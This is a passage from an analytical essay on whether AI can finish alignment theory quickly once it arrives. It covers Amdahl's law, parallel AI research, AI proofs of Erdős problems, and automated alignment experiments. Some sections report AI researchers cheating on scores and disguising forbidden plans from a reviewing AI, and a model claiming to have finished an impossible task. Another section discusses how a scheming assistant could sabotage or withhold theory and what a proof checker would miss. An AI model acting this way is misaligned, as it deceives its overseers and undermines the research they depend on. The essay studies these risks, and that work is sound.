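| 99% | 33.6 | 36.6 | 171 |

With a one-year window, a theory that needs fifteen years is finished in only the last two rows. When *p* is 90%, AI does 10.8 of the remaining twelve years of work in about eleven weeks, but people still need more than fourteen months for the rest, so even infinitely fast AI would not finish the theory in time. A speed-up of 12 requires *p* to exceed about 92% however large *k* is, and with *k* at 50 it must be about 94%. After a six-month delay, the figures are 96% and 98%. With a five-year window, 60% is enough.

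### Whether anything has to stay slow

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses the same limit against the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, whose model had AI speeding up research 250-fold and later 2,000-fold. In the post's example, AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is much better than people at 190 of them and barely better at the other ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research as a whole can go at most 100 times faster.

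Greenblatt replied that AI no better than a person at those ten activities can still do them faster. Nine hundred times as much AI labour could mean 30 times as many copies, each running 30 times as fast. The ten slow activities would then also go 30 times faster, and the limit would rise to 3,000. He used pure mathematics as a simple case because it does not need large computing experiments. If a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians ran at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times faster, because the copies could do or learn anything the originals could.

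If Greenblatt is right, *p* is 1 and *s* equals *k*. The post's author agreed for AI that is at least as good as the best people at everything. But he expected a period in which AI would be incompetent at some activities, such as choosing which experiments to run, and thought many fast copies would be little help there. Much of alignment theory is closer to pure mathematics than to training large models, so it may not have to wait for chips. Whether Amdahl's limit applies depends on whether AI can match good theorists at every part of the work.

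The missing part might be human judgement. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into explaining what one wants, checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. AI can guess what people want in routine work but not in new work. Liang puts frontier research among the hardest cases, because it is new and the quality of its results can't be tested automatically.

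Checking the AI's work could by itself take up all the time available on a short timeline. If AI gets each step right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only about 37% of the time. For each stretch of work to have an 80% chance of being sound, someone would have to check it every 22 steps. A theory with 1,000 steps (an invented figure) would need about 45 checks, and at a week each, these would take most of a year even if the AI worked instantly. If AI got 99.9% of the steps right, four or five checks would be enough. Liang thinks each such gain in reliability takes about as much engineering effort as the last. Liang's model also assumes that AI does not learn while it works, which Liang considers the assumption most likely to fail. AI that learned its supervisors' intentions during a project would need fewer and fewer instructions.

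The time ideas take to mature might also be part of the slow share. A human field may wait decades for a generation that is not attached to the old concepts, but developers could in principle start a new AI with different assumptions as often as they liked. This would not work well at present. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies of one model have much the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

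AI might also avoid the slow steps. A reader of the Amdahl post offered the analogy that people built an aircraft 50,000 times heavier than the largest bird without needing the millions of years that evolution takes. AI systems doing theory might similarly prefer approaches that let them check their own work, though those approaches might miss the questions theorists most want to answer.

### When one skill can make up for another

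Amdahl's formula assumes that nothing can compensate for the slow part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and computing power is unlimited, research capacity can rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people could manage alone. Here σ, which is between 0 and 1 in this case, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, the limit is the same as Amdahl's, and AI that does 90% of tasks can speed research up at most tenfold. When σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold, and a twelvefold speed-up requires AI to do only about 71% of the tasks.

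In alignment theory, compensation might mean that AI proposed such good definitions that a human judge had far fewer bad ones to reject. It might fail if people had to spend just as long understanding a good definition as a bad one. No one knows what σ would be in this field. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the gain in any field depend on similar quantities, namely the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The share is no better known than σ. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say there is no empirical data on which tasks in AI research will probably remain hard to automate, or on how strongly those tasks would limit progress.

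### Why a million copies are not a million times faster

The number of AI researchers a company could run is much larger than any plausible s. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of expert researchers. But copies mostly add parallel labour, and some work has to be done in sequence. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before looking for the next. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

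Economists describe the gain from extra researchers with an exponent, the λ of the takeoff model. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 3/4 for technology in general, which means that 50 times as many researchers make progress about 19 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland, whose subject is AI research, use an exponent of about 0.3 for the step from 4,000 researchers to 200,000, so the same fiftyfold increase makes progress only about three times faster. To speed up twelvefold by adding researchers alone, a field would need about 27 times as many with the higher exponent and about 4,000 times as many with the lower one. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that the exponent itself may fall as the number of researchers grows, since people would share out the most divisible tasks first. The exponent is zero for perfectly serial work, which only faster researchers can speed up.

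Greenblatt and Lifland still expect a large gain overall. They compare an ordinary AI company with one that has a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody of above-average ability. Most people would expect the second company to achieve far less, even with the same total computing power, so they should also expect a company with 50 times as much time and 50 times as many researchers, all of them excellent, to achieve far more. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times more progress on algorithms. If theory sped up as much, a theory that would otherwise take fifteen years could be finished in a one-year window. But his case rests mostly on the researchers' speed and quality, because he gives so little weight to their number.

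AI copies may also be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share every record of their work. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, until they reach another limit. He says researchers have barely studied where that limit is, and proposes giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

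### What the formula leaves out

The calculation treats S as known, but nobody knows it. Suppose theory is equally likely to need 6, 15 or 40 years (again invented figures), with arrival in three years and a one-year window. At human pace, theorists complete four years of work and always fail. With a speed-up of 8.5 they complete 11.5 years and succeed one time in three, and with 14.5 they succeed two times in three. A speed-up below the break-even point for the middle estimate can therefore still raise the chance of success substantially.

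AI might also help theorists before arrival. If it doubled their pace for all three years, they would do six years of work in that time, and would need a speed-up of 9 instead of 12 in a one-year window. If the deadline comes before arrival, AI can help only in this way.

The value of s is an average over the window, and AI would probably be much better at the end than at the start. Most of the theory might therefore appear in the last few months, when the least time remains for people to check it and for developers to use it.

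The formula also takes for granted premise 5, that unfinished theory is worth little.

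## How well AI can do alignment theory

However long the window is, it helps theorists only if AI can do theory. So far, AI has been much better at some parts of the work than others, and it is best where people can easily check the results.

### Proving, stating and judging

Some alignment theory involves proving precise statements, such as the claim that the program reasons its way into taking five dollars instead of ten. Once theorists have written down the program and the logic it uses, that claim is a theorem, and a trained reader can check its proof line by line.

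Someone also has to find the right statement to prove. ARC wants a procedure for estimating rare failures. Before anyone can prove that a procedure works, they have to define "works", including how accurate the procedure must be, for which networks, and in how much computing time. A careless definition can make the statement easy to prove but useless. For example, if it sets no limit on computing time, running the network on every possible input meets it, but that would take far too long. A statement that promises fast, accurate estimates for every network is probably false. The useful statement is somewhere in between, and it isn't in the existing literature.

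Judgments about whether a concept captures what matters are even harder to check. Suppose a theorist proposes that a system has a goal if assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour better than any other description of the same length. Theorists could make this definition exact and prove things about it. But a thermostat might meet the definition, and an AI that hid its aims for a year might not. People could then disagree about whether the definition is wrong or still good enough for some purposes, and no calculation would settle the disagreement.

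Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, drew a similar division in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. In some research, people only need to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they test hypotheses with experiments or check mathematics. In conceptual research they can do neither, so they evaluate it by "just thinking about it". His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks humanity's record of reaching agreement is much weaker. By this division, proving is normal science and judging concepts is conceptual research. Finding statements falls between them, because people can sometimes recognise a bad statement by showing that it is trivial or has a counterexample.

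A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought this understated the conceptual part of normal science. If the commenter is right, AI will have to learn some conceptual judgement to become good at biology or physics, but becoming good at them may also take longer.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The best controlled evidence on how well AI can prove theorems comes from problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked those he thought hardest and most interesting. A person who settled any one of them would earn a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They had one attempt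 per conjecture, a budget of $300, 72 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

Astra settled three more in further attempts with larger budgets. One was a question Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be smaller than any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

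All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and raised the number of conjectures settled from two to five. Astra settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It made 172 attempts at 56 others and settled none of them. At a given level of ability, most problems seem to be either within reach or far out of it, and using more computing power to run extra copies of the same model helps mainly with the few in between.

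A better model may help much more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, by AI or by people. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, some of them in Lean. The total of 700 is not very informative by itself, because it leaves out the problems the AI failed to solve. The list of 68 is more informative because Bloom fixed it in advance, and a quarter of those problems were solved in about two months.

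Checking proofs takes far more work without Lean. In February OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a project called First Proof, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In the project's second round, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe it, thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each submission. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees would have to repeat this work for the next system.

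People still have work to do even when a proof is in Lean. In August OpenAI published ten results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explained that AI had generated the arguments, while staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. As SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

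An informally stated problem can have several formal versions with different answers. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers, where "density" has several exact meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. Mathematicians had known this problem for years and it had only a few possible readings, but nobody has a list of the possible readings of a concept like "goal".

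Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of important lemmas is often much harder than proving them. If that is true of alignment theory too, AI could become superb at proofs without speeding up most of the work, and by Amdahl's law the remaining work would limit the overall speedup.

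Erdős's problems also suit AI because they have short statements and large literatures, and Lean's library already contains most of the definitions they need. Someone who wanted a Lean proof about an agent that reasons about its own code would first have to write many of the definitions, and choosing them is a large part of agent foundations.

A correct proof can also be less useful than it looks. Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture shows that suitable sets exist, but not how large they have to be. Bloom thinks a little more work would fix this. The equivalent in alignment would be a theorem that enough testing will reveal a dangerous system, but that doesn't establish whether "enough" means a million tests or more than anyone could ever run.

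### Alignment experiments with a score

AI has also done well at alignment research where a number measures success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five AI researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted it to a separate evaluator that never showed them the test questions. The best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size.

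For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven failures the people tackled, the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The AI cost about $4 an hour and the people $150. Chen and colleagues admit that the comparison wasn't fair, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. But the result is still somewhat encouraging for theorists who hope for fast AI labour.

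More surprisingly, thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the AI chose its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that current AI systems may not need guidance from experienced people to do research. But people had already decided what counted as success by choosing the benchmarks, and in alignment theory that decision is often the hard part.

The same paper reports a small-scale test of the plan for crunch time, in which each generation of AI helps to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. On an audit covering the ten failures, the resulting model scored 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet had been optimising for that kind of audit, so the two scores are not quite comparable.

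Chen and colleagues expect two difficulties as models become more capable. Some failures will be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, so automated researchers will have no score to improve. Others may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would slow each trial and could let alignment fall behind capabilities. For rare failures, they suggest developing methods that estimate very small risks accurately. ARC is trying to do something close to this, so automated experiments may end up depending on theory for a score.

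### Research without a score

AI does much worse when nobody supplies a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One asked how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model's data no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each question, the AI had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further money for experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors graded the results as if for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave the AI's paper on personas a 2 and its other paper a 1.

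The AI did all of the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Its first hypotheses were close to those the authors had started with. But its judgment was poor. It tested its most ambitious ideas on small datasets that it had picked or made up, and presented their failures as findings. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

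The AI also reviewed its own drafts and sent them to outside AI reviewers. In fifteen rounds, its self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and many of their complaints matched the human experts'. But they listed the fatal problems among dozens of minor ones, and the AI responded to serious criticism by adding caveats to its claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the reviews might be good enough to train better researchers on. They can't be sure, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

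Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and had their own views on how to answer the questions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways, so the result does not depend on one model. But both models are older than Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike Astra, scored zero on the Erdős problems. A repeat with models from late 2026 might go better.

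For theorists, the kind of failure is more worrying than the grades. The questions were experimental, so the AI could have discovered its mistake by running a larger test. No such test would show a theorist that they had given up too early on a good definition of a goal.

### Whether AI can learn work that people cannot grade

Carlsmith still thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, and he doesn't expect AI's ability to be the obstacle. He thinks AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research as well as the best people, not least because it would eventually have to align its own successors. So at least one developer would probably have a capable enough system for some time before losing control. This seems plausible if the AI that takes over is better than people at most things, but it doesn't cover Kokotajlo's example of AI that is good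 at persuasion and little else.

Getting a capable system to do good work is a separate problem, because developers train AI on what they can evaluate. Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that companies that want AI to devise business strategies or cure cancer also need to train it on work that is hard to grade, and will spend heavily on learning how. But they may learn too late if AI automates its own development first. A company might also train AI on easy-to-grade work until it becomes capable enough to do hard-to-grade work, and by then the AI could be far more dangerous. In reply to a commenter, Carlsmith accepted that AI research may be easier to automate than alignment research.

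For conceptual work, he proposes that people first automate the experimental part of alignment research, which they can evaluate fairly well, and then use large amounts of the automated labour to find out how to evaluate the conceptual part. For example, if people can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train an AI on level one and test it on level two, which gives some evidence about level three.

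Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are doubtful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) looks at tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one, or combining many studies into one estimate of risk. If people can't grade a task, they can't directly measure whether skill on an easier one carries over to it. Asking AI to break the task into easier pieces helps only if people judge the pieces better than they judge the whole, and some of the pieces will also be hard to judge.

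The paper argues that this could lead to disaster even if the AI has no bad intentions. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. It may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test of deceptive behaviour a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Current models already oversell their work when a task is too hard. GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts.

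Errors can also arise when individually sound studies are combined. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten studies each have a 30% chance of failing to notice that a new system is deceptive. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI behaves, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all miss the deception, the chance is at least 5%. Studies by copies of one model are more likely to share such a flaw than studies by different people.

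Carlsmith and the institute's researchers mostly agree on this, including the promise of studying how training carries over from one task to another. They differ mainly in how much progress they expect from it. Bowkis and colleagues say considerable effort has produced minimal progress. Science usually recovers from errors of judgement because later results expose them, but here an error might come to light only when a dangerous system is released.

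### Assistants with a reason to fail

All of this becomes harder if the AI doing the research is misaligned. A theory that lets people see and correct an AI's goals threatens any AI whose goals they would correct. Such an AI has a reason to do theory badly, or to do it well and keep the results to itself. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said this leaves people to choose between checking everything the AI does, which slows the work down, and no longer checking, which gives the AI the power to take over.

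Weak checking makes the problem worse because people rarely judge research on its content alone. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts the suspect could have invented one so good. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the detail would be no evidence that the alibi was true. Similarly, readers forgive a gap in a colleague's argument because they trust that the colleague tried to get it right.

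Chen and colleagues found a mild version of this. They reviewed 1,601 methods that their AI researchers proposed and confirmed cheating in 39. In most of these cases, the AI resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitors found these cases partly by reading the AI's chains of thought, which developers may be less able to rely on in later models. Chen and colleagues also say that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

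Carlsmith sees three ways to get useful research despite this danger. Scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, might not arise in the systems people use, or people might detect or prevent it. They might also get good work from an AI that is scheming, though he finds this last option "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require strong checks on the work itself.

Machine-checked proof is the strongest such check. The software that graded the Erdős proofs is designed for submitters who may be trying to cheat. It holds its own copy of the conjecture and accepts a proof only if it proves exactly that statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes a fresh check in isolation. But it checks only whether the statement has been proved, and an assistant could undermine a theory in other ways if it wanted it to fail.

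| What a misaligned assistant might do | Would the proof checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| Submit a proof with a false step | Yes |
| Add a convenient axiom | Yes |
| Change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial | Yes, if people fixed the definitions first |
| Suggest a definition of "safe" that a deceptive system can meet | No |
| Prove true theorems about a case that will never arise | No |
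| Find a proof and withhold it | No |

Withholding is the hardest to detect. Astra used up its budget on most of the 68 conjectures without a result, and Lean cannot show whether a model tried and failed or did not try. There is no reason to suspect Astra of withholding, since it had no obvious motive to leave questions about graphs and prime numbers open, but a scheming AI would have a motive to leave ARC's problem open.

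The protection also depends on someone trustworthy writing the statement. For 18 of the 68 conjectures, AI helped translate the problem into Lean, and Bloom checked that each translation was faithful. He could do that because he already knew what the problems meant. If an assistant invents both the concept and the theorem, there is no earlier version to compare them with.

People could most safely give an untrusted AI theoretical work when they have already agreed on the question. If ARC's mathematicians wrote down exactly what a good estimate of rare failures is, an AI could search for a procedure and a proof, and the mathematicians would not have to trust it. They could also test the procedure on small networks, where failures are common enough to count. In agent foundations, an AI could safely prove theorems about the five-and-ten program. But people would still need a judge they had grounds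 to trust to decide whether a proposed rule for choices like the program's is a good account of how a reasoner should think.

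## Whether unfinished human theory helps AI systems continue the work

The calculations so far assume that AI starts where human theorists stopped. If unfinished theory is worth little, as premise 5 claims, AI would have to start from the beginning, and little would have been lost if the theorists had worked on something else. Whether premise 5 is right depends on what an AI researcher can do with part of a theory.

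### An unfinished agenda as a set of instructions

In April 2025 Nesov gave a five-step argument that research can be worth doing now even if people could not make it useful for decades.

1. At some point AI will be able to do alignment research, first as an assistant to people and later on its own.
2. Someone will then have to decide which lines of research it pursues, and the easiest ones to hand over are those that people have already described clearly.
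3. Any research that people do now changes the selection. Even an agenda full of gaps can serve as a prompt.
4. People can steer an AI along a line of research better, and choose better between lines, if they understand those lines well.
5. So people should make as much partial progress as they can in the years or months before takeoff.

A prompt based on unfinished theory might describe the program that reasons its way into taking five dollars instead of ten. Nobody has a general solution, but theorists can tell an AI system exactly how the program goes wrong, which patches work only for the toy case, and what a general account would have to explain. Without this information, people could only ask the AI to work out how agents should make decisions. The AI would have to choose which puzzles matter, and people would depend much more on its judgement.

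Nesov's argument holds even if AI is certain to arrive soon, whereas the usual defence of theory is that AI may arrive later than expected. Manheim agreed with Nesov but also relies partly on the usual defence. He added that superintelligence may be far off even if an early form of AGI is close, and that methods for aligning the early form may not work on superintelligence.

Nesov thought the argument applied mainly to agent foundations. Interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a trained network, could plausibly be useful within a few years without any handover. The same is true of AI control, which tries to get safe work out of AI that may be untrustworthy.

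One reader compared theory with research on ageing, which some people call pointless because they expect AI to solve ageing. Much of that research follows slow processes in living bodies for decades, and AI will be able to do more with the data if people start collecting it earlier. The comparison is only partly right, because AI cannot go back to take blood samples from 2026, but it could in principle discover any theorem or definition that people failed to find. Early theory therefore saves time and adds human judgement, but it is easier to replace than early data.

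Another reader asked whether the argument extended to very ambitious projects, such as emulating a brain without scanning it. If a project needs a vast amount of superintelligent work, the human start might contribute almost nothing. Human progress also made little difference in the theory example, where three years of work on a fifteen-year theory reduced the speed-up needed in a one-year window only from 15 to 12. If partial theory is worth much more than that, it must be because it improves the AI's own work.

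### Adding and multiplying

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two simple models of how human and AI work combine. It responds to people who say that most of the important safety work will happen at crunch time, so work done now hardly matters. They seem to assume the additive model, in which solving alignment takes a fixed amount of research, people do some of it and AI does more, and only the total matters.

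In the multiplicative model, human experts act something like research managers and AI systems like their graduate students. The main limit is how well people can direct the AI and judge its output, so better human understanding makes all of the AI's work more useful. In the invented example below, AI effort is 100 in every row.

| Human understanding | Additive total | Multiplicative total |
|---|---|---|
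| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 102 | 200 |
| 3 | 103 | 300 |

Raising human understanding from 2 to 3 increases the additive total by about 1% and the multiplicative total by half. If AI effort grew to 1,000, the same increase would still add 1 to the additive total but 1,000 to the multiplicative one. So under the multiplicative model, better AI makes earlier study of the problem more valuable. Gietelink Oldenziel guesses that each unit of research experience people gain today is worth ten at crunch time. He also thinks they should start now on very ambitious ideas, which the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

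He also finds the additive assumption behind some calls for a pause. Most people who want a pause admit that it cannot last forever and that its purpose is to buy time for alignment. Unless they expect a very long pause, they must think research will speed up.

Neither the additive nor the multiplicative model can be right in general. Extending the multiplicative table to a human understanding of 50 would give a total of 5,000, but a supervisor who already understands a problem thoroughly gains little from more study. The table's top row is also too pessimistic when a machine can check the answers. Anthropic's experiments on well-measured alignment failures look additive, or as if the AI barely needed the people. On Kirgis and colleagues' unscored questions, a good supervisor might have rescued much of the AI's work, as the multiplicative model would predict.

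Agent foundations has no score either, so the multiplicative model probably fits it better. One reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post described a small-scale version of the effect. He found a language model useful only on questions he could almost answer already, because then he could notice when its answer missed the point and quickly recognise a correct one. He needed both skills because the model usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a correct one.

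The same reader suggested that the multiplier might be negative for some people, or that AI might act more like an exponent on human competence. If 1 is the break-even level and AI raises competence to the tenth power, someone at 1.1 ends up at about 2.6 and someone at 0.9 at about 0.35. Small differences in human judgement then become large differences in results, and stronger AI makes them larger. A theorist with a slightly wrong idea of what a goal is might do more damage with a thousand AI assistants than alone.

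Early study is also valuable only if people can't catch up quickly later. If AI could teach a newcomer everything about ARC's problem in a month, a theorist who had spent three years on it would be only a month ahead. A month is still a significant lead if crunch time lasts a year. And learning to judge which questions in a field are good has usually taken people much longer than learning its results.

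### Expertise in one problem or oversight for all of them

A commenter accepted that supervision would be the bottleneck but drew a different conclusion. Someone who wants AI to solve a favourite problem in early crunch time can prepare either by working on that problem, to supervise the AI as a professor would, or by working on scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, such as reading a model's chain of thought, monitoring its internal activity, formal verification, and debate between models.

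He expected oversight to help more. He thought the need for an expert supervisor would not last long, whereas companies might be unable to use their most powerful models at all if their oversight was too weak to prevent a catastrophe. With good oversight, they could use a stronger model at the same level of risk. In the earlier example, if oversight raises the amount of AI effort that people can safely use from 100 to 150, the multiplicative total rises from 200 to 300, the same as raising human understanding from 2 to 3. Unlike expertise in one problem, better oversight helps with every problem.

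Gietelink Oldenziel replied that "the same level of risk" is meaningless because no one can measure it. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from 0.0001% to 99%, and he saw no scientific way to narrow the range without the kind of fundamental progress that the commenter wanted to postpone. The commenter answered that experts would disagree much less about a particular model in a particular deployment after testers had spent time attacking it. If probabilities were still a problem, the commenter added, people could instead say that a safety team was equally worried about two plans.

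The commenter is right that a team can compare two plans without agreeing on a probability, but it may be equally worried by both because it understands neither. Worry based on past tests is least reliable for failures that tests almost never produce, and ARC wants theory that would estimate how likely those failures are. Some theory is therefore oversight research, and the advice to work on oversight supports doing it. The commenter's objection is much stronger against theorists whose results would help with only their own problem, and against anyone who assumes that the job of supervisor will last.

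### Who would assign AI to theory

Even if a half-finished theory would help AI systems continue the work, they might never be put to work on it. Nikola Jurkovic argued in a reply to Nesov that the agents at an AI company will pursue a line of research only if the company's leaders choose it, or if the leaders let the agents choose and the agents pick it. He concluded that theorists who expect AI to finish their work should now spend much of their effort on building credibility and a widely accepted account of how the work reduces risk, because otherwise all of the work would probably have been for nothing.

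Jurkovic conceded that AI agents might see the value of an unpopular agenda and persuade the leaders to fund it. But the agenda's survival would then depend on the AI's judgement about what matters, and Nesov hoped human research would reduce that dependence.

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thought Jurkovic was worrying about the wrong people. He argued that no company was far ahead of the others and that the best models did not stay private for long. As long as one leading company kept selling access, outside researchers could use nearly the best AI on any question, as they already did. He concluded that theorists should learn to use AI systems well for research, whatever the companies' leaders think.

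Lucas Teixeira objected that companies have far more computing power than anyone else. Once AI could automate research, they would use more of that power for their own projects and sell less of it, so outsiders could not compete. An outside group might finish its theory faster than before and still be too late, because alignment has to stay ahead of capabilities.

Wentworth replied that at least five companies had plenty of computing power, and that it would be enough for one of them to sell access. He expected most developers to go on selling it, because building models and using them are different skills. He also doubted that computing power would limit alignment research. This doubt is more plausible for theory than for most safety work, since an agent trying out definitions needs no large training runs. But millions of AI researchers would still need chips to run on, and a theorist who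 could afford to run ten would work much more slowly than a company running ten thousand.

Thane Ruthenis gave several reasons why companies might stop selling. A model good enough for cyberwarfare could bring lawsuits and political pressure. If AI became able to run a business on its own, a developer might earn more by starting businesses than by renting out the AI. Or companies might sell their best models only to large, vetted customers who could pay very high prices. He also pointed out that if progress sped up, a rival 90 days behind would be much further behind in ability, perhaps as far as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. Those two models came out about four years apart, so a 90-day gap would be that large only if progress were some sixteen times faster than it was then. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, 90 days would bring about as much progress as six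 months at the earlier pace.

Events since that exchange partly support each side. Anthropic's halt to general releases of frontier models in November 2026 is close to what Ruthenis predicted, but Google was still releasing models. If every leading company stopped general releases, outside theorists would depend on special access. Ruthenis suggested that a company friendly to safety researchers should arrange such access early and share it among a varied group of them.

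Outside organisations are already trying to work without the companies' approval. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) describes the plans of Sequent, a new alignment research organisation since renamed Resolution. It wants principled reasons to believe that a system that behaves well in training and tests will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world. It calls the approach of most leading AI companies "essentially reactive", because their methods work but give little idea of when they will fail. It also plans to automate much of its own research, and expects theory to help identify promising directions for AI to pursue. If that works, it will be good evidence for the multiplicative model. It will also show whether a group outside the companies can get enough AI labour.

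Jurkovic expected human experts to have another route into the companies. For a time AI may be excellent at carrying out research but poor at managing it, so companies will want to hire experts to supervise large numbers of agents. They are less likely to hire people without recognisable credentials or good relations with the industry. This is a problem for agent foundations, where much of the work appears on web forums. A theorist whom no company hires can still leave written notes for the AI, but cannot correct it when it misunderstands them.

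### What else the theorists could do

In his reply to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël estimated a tenfold loss in usefulness. He agreed that a future AI would be better off with a half-finished paper on decision theory than with nothing, but asked how much better, and what people would give up to write it.

Gietelink Oldenziel's tenfold gain is as much a guess as Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold loss. Even if the loss is right, whether someone should work on theory still depends on what else they could do. Suppose a year of theory would be worth 10 units if people had plenty of time and is worth 1 unit now. An engineer who could do 5 units of monitoring work in that year would do more good on monitoring, while a mathematician who could do only half a unit would do more good on theory. Theory takes more of people's time than money, since it needs salaries but little computing power, at least until people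 start paying for AI to do it.

Charbel-Raphaël also feared that handing over a wrong agenda would entrench its mistakes. An AI that took its assumptions from such an agenda might spend all of crunch time proving theorems about the wrong notion of a goal. If crunch time lasts only a year, nobody may notice the mistake before it ends, even if theory is easier to abandon than a profitable but unsafe network design. A field with several competing agendas would be safer than one with a single popular agenda, provided people gave AI labour to more than one of them.

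He suggested giving future AI less but better guidance, perhaps about method or how to verify results. Another commenter similarly wrote that if AI that can help with research is close, the most important things to prepare are a framework for verifying an approach, so that people can hand it off, and information about whether the approach can ultimately work. Both would be useful even if the agenda was wrong, since they would help the AI's supervisors find that out.

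The two suggestions change what counts as partial progress. Ten proved lemmas would be progress towards a finished theory, but an AI that could finish the theory could probably prove them itself. A clear argument that the central definition fails would add nothing to the theory, but it might save an AI team months of crunch time. Premise 5 is most plausible for lemmas and least plausible for arguments like this one.

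### If the AI has other aims

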